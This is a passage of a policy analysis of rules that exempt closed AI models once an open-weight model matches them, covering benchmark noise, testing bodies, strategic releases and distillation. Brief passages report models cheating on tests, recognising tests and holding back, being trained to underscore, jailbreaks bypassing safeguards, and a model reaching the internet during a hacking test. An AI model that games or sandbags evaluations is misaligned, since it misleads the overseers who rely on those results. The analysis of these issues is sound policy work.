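GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on the yardstick. In October it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index. K3.1 Pro scored 55, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the time. On Epoch AI's cyber index Astra scored 171, and the best open model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Under a pegged exemption with no margin, the results are:

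| Yardstick | GPT-6 Astra | Best open model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 53 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Free from November 4 |
| Cyber index | 171 | 160 (GLM-5.3) | Restricted |

If the regulator had counted models as soon as developers announced them, Astra would have been free of restrictions under the general index 12 days earlier, on October 23. Under the cyber index, it would have been free only if the margin were at least 11 points, which is most of the 14 points the closed frontier had gained since GPT-5.4 in March.

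K3.1 Pro may have raised the cyber baseline since then. But AISI found it about as capable as a closed model from June, so Astra would probably still be above the line. If the gap on hacking stays at four to seven months, the restriction would last about that long from Astra's launch.

The general index is the wrong measure for a rule about hacking. Using it would lift restrictions on the first model that OpenAI had placed at the Critical level for hacking, because a Chinese model scored slightly higher on an average of other skills. Astra's standing also varies between general indexes. Artificial Analysis had it level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI's general index put it three points ahead and in joint first place. A rule that covers several dangers needs a separate comparison for each, and a model should stay restricted for any danger on which it is still ahead of the best open model.

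### Why the highest score is usually too high

The baseline is the highest score among all open models, and the model with the highest score has often been lucky as well as good. Suppose ten open models are equally capable, each with a true score of 100. Every test result contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 97 and 103. The average score is still 100. But the highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

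expected baseline ≈ 100 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 104.6

Now take a closed model with a true score of 103 and suppose the regulator measures it exactly. It is better than every open model, yet there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten scores above 103 and frees it. The bias grows with the number of candidates and with the size of the error:

| Equally good open models | Expected baseline, error of 3 points | Expected baseline, error of 1 point |
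|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 103.5 | 101.2 |
| 10 | 104.6 | 101.5 |
| 20 | 105.6 | 101.9 |
| 50 | 106.7 | 102.2 |

An error of 3 points is realistic. When a model solves about 21 of 100 targets, as V4.1-Flash did in BB Arena's test, chance alone gives a standard error of about four points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, but most are too weak to reach the top by luck, so the bias depends on how many are close to the best. If one model is ten points ahead of all the others, the bias nearly disappears.

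Averaging nine independent tests of each model would cut the error from 3 points to 1. Each test would need different questions, because repeating the same ones can't correct for a set that happens to suit one model. A method that needs fewer tests is to find the top scorer, test it again on new questions and use only the second result. In the example, that result would average 100. When the models aren't equally good, the top scorer is sometimes not the best one, so the second result will be slightly too low on average.

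A margin makes the bias worse. In the example, a margin of 3 should put the line at 103, but on average the line would be at 107.6. A regulator who adds a margin to protect developers from measurement error should therefore retest the top open model first. Otherwise, the rule will allow for the same error twice, both times in the developer's favour.

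## Who measures the baseline and when the line moves

Somebody has to choose the tests for a pegged rule, run them and announce the result. The preamble to the abandoned Diffusion rule assigned this work to the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU's code, which is still in use, does not name anyone to make the comparison.

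### The candidates

| Candidate | Legal power | Access to closed models | Tests | Time to a first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Guidelines only | Versions with some safeguards switched off | Public and non-public | About 3 weeks after the weights came out (GLM-5.3) |
| UK AISI | None over US or EU rules | Similar, by agreement | Public and private | 1 week after launch, with CAISI (Kimi K3) |
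| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models | Can request it by law | The law sets none | No set time |
| Epoch AI and similar groups | None | Mostly what customers get | Their own and other people's | Within about two months (GLM-5.3) |
| Developers | None over rivals | Full, but only to their own models | Public and in-house | Launch day |

CAISI has good access but little power or money. Just Security notes that NIST can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, so BIS or Congress would have to write CAISI's results into a rule. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISI has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. Two former officials say the government recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

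Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the closer tie to bring the centre more money. Under a pegged exemption, political pressure could push the baseline up to free American closed models from restrictions, or down to make Chinese developers look further behind.

GLM-5.3, the subject of a September assessment, is the newest model on NIST's list of the centre's publications. A rule that relied on CAISI would therefore have had an out-of-date baseline in early December, a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The list also includes two later guidance documents, so ABC News's further report that the centre has stopped publishing its research is a little too strong.

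The British institute has more money and has tested closed models with their safeguards off. But it depends on the goodwill of the companies that provide those models, and no American or European official has to accept its results.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. But it must first consult a board of member states, and it can use the power only to check whether a company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The power would therefore suit a dispute over whether one closed model is inferior to the best open one much better than a routine ranking of models.

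Independent groups are free to publish their findings, but some work for the companies they rate. According to Tech Policy Press, the testing firm Irregular was Meta's outside vendor when a misconfiguration let a closed Meta model reach the internet during a hacking test. Irregular also publishes assessments of open models that compete with Meta's. It may do both jobs honestly, but a regulator would want to know who its customers are.

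Developers have the clearest conflict of interest. A month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The finding may well be right, but it also helps Anthropic market Claude. If an exemption were pegged to the best open-weight model, Anthropic would also have an interest in a Chinese open model scoring high, because that could free Anthropic's own models from a duty.

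### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how an official comparison works. It compared GLM-5.2 with three closed American models and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open one. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
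| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; non-public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

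Carnegie Mellon researchers developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target.

To combine the tests, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, and CAISI can estimate a missing score, as it did for DeepSeek's hacking puzzles. On CAISI's scale, a lead of x points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

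10^(x/400)

If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 200 points higher has about a 76% chance and a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

With GLM-5.2 as the baseline and no margin, a pegged exemption based on either hacking test would have freed none of the three closed models. An exemption based on school mathematics would have freed Opus 4.8 and even Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. All five models score at least 95% on the mathematics test.

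CAISI took sensible precautions. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. The design still has weaknesses for setting a legal threshold:

- Details of the setup changed the scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on the mathematics tests.
- All the ExploitBench flaws are in one program, so a model that happens to know V8 well will look better at hacking in general.
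- CAISI did not try removing GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards, as an attacker could. This probably made little difference for hacking, since the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in a separate check.
- In biology, CAISI measured whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A regulator could not take a baseline for biological danger from that.

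GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also changed between reports, from 21.4% in the first to 24% two weeks later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The standard error in the first report was only 0.9 points. The second report doesn't explain the 2.6-point difference, which would exceed a two-point margin.

That second report also shows that testing quickly can make results less precise. UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and before anyone could download the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, so K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others. K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). That gap is wide enough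 to be clear even from a rushed test, but a close result would need more thorough testing.

The full assessment of GLM-5.2 took longer. CAISI finished it 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days after that.

### What developers report

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI, using a software test it had written itself, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. A rule about coding ability would have exempted Opus 4.7 from restrictions if it had used Z.ai's description, but not even Opus 4.6 if it had used CAISI's test. Z.ai published no results on hacking tests.

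Developers don't always exaggerate. Z.ai said on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But the institute published its evaluation on October 30, about nine weeks after the weights came out, so a regulator could not have known until then whether to believe Z.ai.

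The larger problem is what developers leave out. The RAND review *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and it proposes standards to address this. Only one family met the first four standards, and most met none of them.

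These are standards for evaluating risk, so a family that fails them may still have plenty of ordinary benchmark scores. Developers' reports might be enough to identify the leading candidates for a rule about general ability, but the regulator would have incomplete evidence on 36 of the 37 families if the rule were about dangerous abilities. Treating a missing result as a low score would make the baseline too low, while filling the gap with the developer's general claims could make it too high. An American regulator also has few ways to make a Chinese developer run more tests.

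Evaluations of closed models have a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers they choose. CAISI's reports are an exception, though they have no legal effect. A regulator should therefore use developers' reports to decide which models to test first and use its own results to set the line.

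### Four ways to move the line

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about August 28, 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and GPT-5.4 scored 157. Suppose a pegged exemption with no margin uses that index, and GPT-5.4 was still restricted in August.

| How the line moves | Who acts | When GPT-5.4 becomes free | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically on release | Nobody | About August 28 | Nobody, because there is no decision |
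| On fixed dates, each quarter | The testing body | October 1 | Anyone who comments on the draft figure |
| On petition | OpenAI, then an agency | By late December | OpenAI, if the agency refuses |
| By official discretion | A senior official | Any day, or never | Probably nobody |

On August 28, nobody outside Z.ai had tested the released model. CAISI's assessment came about 20 days later and Epoch AI's in October. In the meantime, even under the automatic route, which looks fastest, OpenAI would have had to decide at its own risk whether 157 was lower than a number nobody had measured. A cautious company would wait, but a less cautious one might act on Z.ai's claims.

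Faster official testing would shorten that period. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI and its British counterpart needed a week for a preliminary test of K3, so three days would probably allow only a rough result.

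With fixed dates, companies know when the line can change. GLM-5.3 would have counted from October 1, since CAISI finished testing it two weeks earlier. If Z.ai had published the weights on September 20 and testing had again taken 20 days, the model would have counted only from January 1, 103 days after its release. Monthly dates would shorten the wait but leave less time for testing and comments.

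Under a petition system, the company that wants relief has to gather the evidence. If the agency had the four months that export law allows for a foreign-availability claim, OpenAI could have waited until December 28 for a decision. K3.1 Pro would have been out for almost two months by then, so the agency would have been ruling on an open model that was no longer the newest contender. Companies petition only for changes that help them, so a fair procedure would also let a safety group or a rival argue that the baseline was too high.

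An official with full discretion could have acted on the day CAISI published its findings, or could have refused because GPT-5.4 posed some danger that the index didn't measure. But developers can't plan around such decisions, especially when the criteria are secret. The August framework for testing new models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Challenging a decision in court would be hard because the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. If the rule were an export control, this exemption would limit appeals under the other three routes too.

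Fixed dates seem the best of the four options for most duties. They give the testing body time to check a surprising result, and a short comment period would let companies point out mistakes before the line moves. Petitions could then deal with any remaining errors.

### The two errors

If the baseline is too high, the rule leaves closed models unrestricted even when they are more capable than anything people can download. If it is too low, the rule restricts closed models that are no more capable than open-weight ones. Their developers lose sales and honest users lose a tool, while malicious users can still get the same ability from an open-weight model.

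Slow testing can set the baseline too low, while noisy testing tends to set it too high. Published weights stay available, so the best available open model can't get worse after a test, and an accurate but old score may be too low but not too high. When many open models are tested with noise, the highest score is likely to be partly luck, so it tends to overstate what the best model can do. A regulator whose tests are both slow and noisy can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

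How much accuracy matters depends on which error costs more. Let p be the probability that a closed model really is better than the best open one. Let H be the cost of freeing it wrongly and L the cost of restricting it wrongly. Freeing it is the better choice if

p × H < (1 − p) × L, which means p < L / (L + H)

If wrongly lifting the restrictions on a model is as bad as wrongly keeping them, the regulator should lift them whenever the probability that the model is better than the best open-weight model is below 50%. If wrongly lifting them is nine times as bad, that probability must be below 10%.

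In CAISI's results on the science questions, GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8, and each score had a standard error of 2 points. If the two errors were independent and nothing else were known about the models, there would be a 43% chance that Opus 4.8 was really better. A rule that compared only the scores would still lift the restrictions on Opus 4.8. If wrongly lifting them were nine times as bad as wrongly keeping them, the open model should need a lead of about 3.6 points before they are lifted. If it were 99 times as bad, the lead should be about 6.6 points.

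The margin should therefore sometimes be negative. For help with biological weapons, for example, the regulator should have clear evidence that an open model is ahead before it lifts any restriction. A positive margin makes sense when wrongly keeping a restriction does more harm than wrongly lifting it, as might be true of a burdensome duty that prevents little harm.

It also matters whether officials can undo the mistake. They can order skipped safety tests later, but they can't recall weights that somebody has copied abroad or that a release cap wrongly let a developer publish.

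### Public and secret tests

Anyone can check results on a public test, but developers can also train for it. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36.3 points on PortBench, CAISI's non-public test. Training on the public questions could explain part of the difference. But the two tests also measure different skills, and scores on the public one may be closer together because it is easier.

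GLM-5.2 was far behind American models on PortBench, but only the American government can run that test. Z.ai can't see the questions, so it can't dispute the results by pointing to a bad one. A sceptic in Beijing could object to the results for these reasons, but the objection would be stronger if GLM-5.2 hadn't also been far behind on ExploitBench, where the evidence is public.

Secrecy may also protect the test questions from some developers more than others. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so Z.ai never saw the questions. It queried the American closed models through cloud services, where the operator could in principle record the questions unless a contract or technical controls prevented it. NIST is nevertheless adding more tests that rely on secrecy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new programme that will grade models on exclusive data.

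Both kinds of test can give a misleading baseline if a model cheats or holds back. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests. If testers count answers obtained this way as correct, the baseline ends up too high. A model that recognises a test could also hold back, which would make the baseline too low. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models almost never recognised tests at first, but within a few months did so nearly as often as American models. Testers therefore have to examine what a model did as well as count its correct answers.

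A test can also be too hard to be useful. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, its set of long hacking tasks. A pegged exemption based on that test would have covered every closed model, because none scored above the baseline of zero. Closed models began solving tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so in July.

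A regulator could combine secret and public tests by using secret questions for the official score and publishing the old questions once it has replaced them. Companies could then challenge past results, although a successful challenge might come too late to help them. For a quicker check when a decision is close, an outside body such as the British institute could also run the secret test.

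## How firms and governments can move the baseline

The baseline depends on what developers decide to publish, however carefully a regulator measures it, so a company can raise it by uploading a strong model. A government can slow the baseline's rise by making strong models harder to train, copy or release, and both companies and governments have some reasons for acting that are unrelated to safety.

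### When a release pays

A strategic release is one that a developer makes partly to change which models a rule covers. Suppose a pegged exemption still restricts a firm's closed model. The firm can publish a model strong enough to raise the baseline and free the closed one, or it can wait for another developer to do so. Publishing pays if

K × g + S > R

- K is the compliance cost the firm would save each month.
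- g is the remaining gap in months, until another developer would publish an equally strong model anyway.
- S is the firm's gain from related products, such as chips, hosting or support.
- R is the revenue it loses because people can now get the published model free.

Suppose K is $20 million, g is six months and S is $50 million. The left side is then $170 million, so the firm publishes if R is below that. These figures are invented.

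Without the rule, the firm would publish only if R were below $50 million, the value of S. The rule therefore changes the decision only when R is between $50 million and $170 million. Outsiders rarely know R, so it is hard to prove that a release was strategic.

The size of K depends on the duty. If the rule only requires a safety report that costs $1 million a month to maintain, the left side falls to $56 million and the rule hardly affects the decision. A severe restriction raises K and can also reduce R, because a firm that can't sell its model at all loses no current sales by giving it away. A peg attached to something like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which led the company to switch them off, would therefore tempt a firm to give its model away much more than a peg attached to a testing duty would.

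R also depends on the gap, because the firm would lose many of those sales anyway once another developer published an equal model. Let r be the revenue the firm loses in each month of the gap. Then R = r × g, and publishing pays if

S > (r − K) × g

With r at $30 million and the other figures unchanged, the firm keeps its model closed when the gap is six months, because publishing would lose it $180 million and gain it $170 million. Publishing pays once the gap falls below five months, or below about 19 days if r is $100 million. A firm with a very profitable model will therefore publish when open developers have almost caught up, and its release will hardly change the baseline.

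### Who gains from a higher baseline

The three firms in this table are also invented:

| Firm | K × g | S | R | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has one leading model and would have to give it away | $120 million | $50 million | $900 million | No |
| Has a newer model to sell and gives away the old one | $120 million | $50 million | $60 million | Yes, because of the rule |
| Rents out computers and has no restricted model | $0 | $200 million | $20 million | Yes, with or without the rule |

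A firm with one leading model gains little by raising the baseline. If the rule allows no margin above the best open-weight model, the firm has to publish a model at least as strong as the one its customers pay for, so it can't exempt its best model from the restrictions and also keep it closed. Under the EU's code, publishing an equally strong model wouldn't be enough, because a model that only ties with the best open one isn't exempt.

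A firm loses much less by publishing its old model if it has a newer one, since many customers have already switched. The newer model normally stays restricted because it scores higher than the old one, but a rule may allow models to exceed the best open-weight model by some margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points, the old model scores 100 and the newer one scores 103. Publishing the old model raises the limit to 103, so the newer model is no longer restricted either. A generous margin therefore makes it cheaper for a firm to escape restrictions by publishing a model.

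When a firm raises the baseline by releasing an open-weight model, its rivals benefit too. If two firms have equally strong closed models, a release by either one loosens the restrictions on both, so each has a reason to wait for the other to release first.

Chip and cloud companies can gain from wider availability of models even if they have no restricted model of their own. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that more widely available models mean more customers for the Nvidia chips that run them. Those customers could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Lambert (2026) sees a similar incentive for Microsoft and Meta in *6 months to live for open models*, since both benefit if the models people use alongside their products become cheap.

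Chinese developers also hope that open models will win them market share and then revenue from cloud and support services, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese when BOFIT wrote in August.

Open-weight releases bring the Chinese state benefits beyond sales. In *Two Loops*, published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026, outsiders had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that this openness helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with limited computing power.

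A rival state would gain less from the exemption itself, because the American models it frees are no better than the one the state's own developers have just published. Related restrictions may matter more. For example, a strong Chinese release could also have loosened the Diffusion rule's limits on training in foreign data centres. Under the release cap that American officials discussed in July 2026, Chinese developers could have held back American open models by publishing only their weaker models.

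### Clustering below a release cap

A release cap gives developers a reason to publish models that score at or just below the cap. Suppose the cap is 94 and five developers have models that score 90, 93, 95, 97 and 100. The developers at 90 and 93 can publish as planned. The other three can publish an earlier version, train a smaller model or remove some skills until the score is 94. The open models then score 90, 93, 94, 94 and 94, although three of the developers have models that score higher.

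No government has enforced a release cap, so this is a prediction. Moonshot voluntarily limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, which shows that a developer can hold back one skill and still publish a strong model.

Clustering near the limit makes scores less informative. A developer can train a model to do badly on the official test while leaving most of its ability intact, and users may recover it with a little fine-tuning. An honest developer might also test several versions near the limit and publish one that happened to score low enough. A regulator should therefore fine-tune models near the limit and test them on questions the developer hasn't seen before approving them.

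When many models are nearly equal, the highest score is also more likely to be partly luck. A regulator who used that score could raise the cap even though no model had improved.

### What is known about motives

No developer is known to have published weights to shift a pegged rule, but there has been little opportunity to do so. The American exemption never took effect in practice, and the European one covers only security duties.

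The closest documented example is Phil Zimmermann's hurried release of PGP in 1991, ahead of a different kind of law.

In 2026 Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, made the clearest call to publish for political reasons. He urged an American company to release a model comparable to the best Chinese ones as soon as possible, arguing that this would shift the debate away from the idea that only China builds strong open models, and does so by distillation. He thought Reflection AI, an American developer that hadn't yet launched a public model, might need to release whatever it had to save its business plan. He wanted to prevent a restriction, which is a broader aim than raising a baseline, and his advice isn't evidence that anyone followed it.

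Lambert quotes a report that Reflection's representative had already argued, at a meeting on June 9, that open models should be exempt from the planned federal framework based on their capabilities. This shows Reflection's interest in where the line is drawn, but not why any company published a model.

Other accounts infer motives from timing or business interests. On July 24, companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposing premature restrictions on open models. Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight ai* notes that this was three days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights and eight days before the deadline for the White House framework, and concludes that the signatories were positioning themselves in advance. They may have been, but an open debate about banning Chinese models would also explain the date.

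Forlini's account of Nvidia's interests is also an inference. It shows that Nvidia would profit from open models, which doesn't make its stated reasons insincere. Establishing that a release was strategic would require more direct evidence, such as an internal document comparing publication with the cost of compliance.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology in large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve defence or core government functions.

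AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that China's proposed controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. They would also not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

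The exemption is closer to the American exclusion for published weights than to a pegged exemption, because it lifts controls on technology that somebody has published. As reported, the draft doesn't compare unpublished models with the best open one, so a closed model would not become exempt just because a stronger one was public.

A Chinese developer that expects trouble getting a licence could still gain by publishing early, since its technology would then be public. The government has limited this by requiring exporters to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, before the rules are final. The public consultation on the rules closed on November 15.

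Early signs suggest that Beijing wants to supervise open releases rather than stop them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as reporting that the two developers had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". In July, Xi Jinping had again praised open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Chinese laboratory leaders at the same conference reported no pressure to close their models. But Reuters reported that month that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

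This matters for any American pegged rule because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If Beijing refused permission for the next few strong releases, the baseline would stay where it was, and American closed models would remain restricted for longer. Chinese licensing officials would then partly decide when the rule stopped applying to American companies.

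### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

American policy could push the baseline up instead. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed that Congress protect the leading laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

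The companies' request for antitrust protection has some outside support. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security. The Manhattan Institute would also require the companies to give the public something in return.

The think tank argues that American open releases are irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and choose Chinese models instead. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Any company with servers can host an open model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. This benefits customers, but it is also why R is high for the laboratories.

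In the release inequality, antitrust protection adds a further gain, A:

K × g + S + A > R

With the earlier figures and R at $250 million, a firm would publish only if the protection were worth more than $80 million to it. A firm that expects little benefit from cooperating with rivals could decline.

Scheduled releases would raise the baseline only if the delay were shorter than the time other open developers need to catch up. If they caught up in four months, American developers publishing each model a year after launch would give users more choice without raising the baseline. A three-month delay would raise it. The risk evaluation might also block the release of models with dangerous skills, so the baseline could rise on a general index while staying the same on a test of hacking or biology.

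The schedule would make a pegged rule easier to plan around, because firms would know roughly when the next strong release was due. It would also reduce an American regulator's dependence on decisions made in China. But the government would be encouraging the releases that loosen its restrictions, so the evaluators would need to be independent of both the companies and the officials promoting American models.

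### What chip controls can reach

Governments can also try to keep the baseline low. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models even after developers lose control of published weights, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints. For example, a government can block the sale of a chip or order an American company to stop serving a model.

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not lower the baseline that matters for misuse, because criminals could still download the models. Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not address the threats he worried about. A regulator could exclude banned models from the official baseline, but that baseline would then understate the capabilities available to people.

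Anthropic also supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing capable models before release. Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the models have open weights. He expects chip controls to address it directly and to slow the training of dangerous open models as a side effect.

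The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers control over computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. Yet on July 15, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Albergotti (2026) judged in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that controls on chip sales had kept China from developing full frontier models but had not stopped it from making efficient ones with the help of distillation. Nvidia, which wants looser controls, argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology.

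Under a pegged rule, successful chip controls would also keep American models restricted for longer. If the controls halved the open models' monthly gain, a six-month restriction would last a year. An American firm would then have more to gain from a strategic release, because K × g would rise from $120 million to $240 million in the illustrative case. R would probably rise too, because the firm's model would stay ahead of free competitors for longer.

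### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions or tasks to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than training the model to learn the same skills from scratch.

If open developers distil closed models, each new closed model helps raise the baseline, and its own restrictions are lifted once the baseline is high enough. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or better. On that view, stopping distillation would widen the gap. If a third of the open models' monthly gain came from distillation, a six-point lead that would have lasted six months would last nine without it.

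A pegged exemption could also give a closed developer less reason to stop distillation, because the developer's own restriction would end if somebody distilled its model and published an equally strong open-weight one. Most developers would presumably still prefer to keep their customers, and there is no evidence that any has tolerated distillation to escape a restriction.

The US government has backed the companies' accusation. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American firms, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry had already rejected a similar charge about Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, which denied that Chinese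 companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries.

Lambert described the campaign against distillation as regulatory capture, meaning that companies were using regulation to protect their position. He complained in July that Anthropic had recommended policies while sharing minimal technical evidence. He argued that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it says, it should be able to secure its API or else not offer the models through one. He noted that outsiders had gained access to Mythos even during its most limited trial. The only good solution he saw was to let the laboratories protect themselves.

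Lambert has a point about incentives, since Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals were shut out. But Anthropic may also have a real security problem, and imperfect security at the interface doesn't justify ignoring people who exploit it.

The open letter distinguishes ordinary distillation, which developers widely use to improve and test models, from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. It calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts. Anthropic, which did not sign, says it supports the same approach, so it and the signatories disagree less about the principle than about what a targeted measure would look like.

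Firms have few legal options against distillation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. Treating distillation as intellectual property theft might cover more cases, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has said his agency sees it that way. Supporters of open models worry that this approach could restrict even independently developed models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

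### Testing before open release

Testing could keep the baseline down by keeping dangerous models off the internet. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, with less capable ones exempt. Amodei rejects the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a strong model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He also mentions research into training methods that might make open models safer, and would use test results to judge how risky a release is.

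The letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones. They support rigorous evaluation and safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That condition is hard to apply to biology, where the first demonstrated harm could be an outbreak.

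By early August, 235 companies had signed the open letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google signed after their absence drew attention (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic as left alone to defend a business model that all three companies still depend on.

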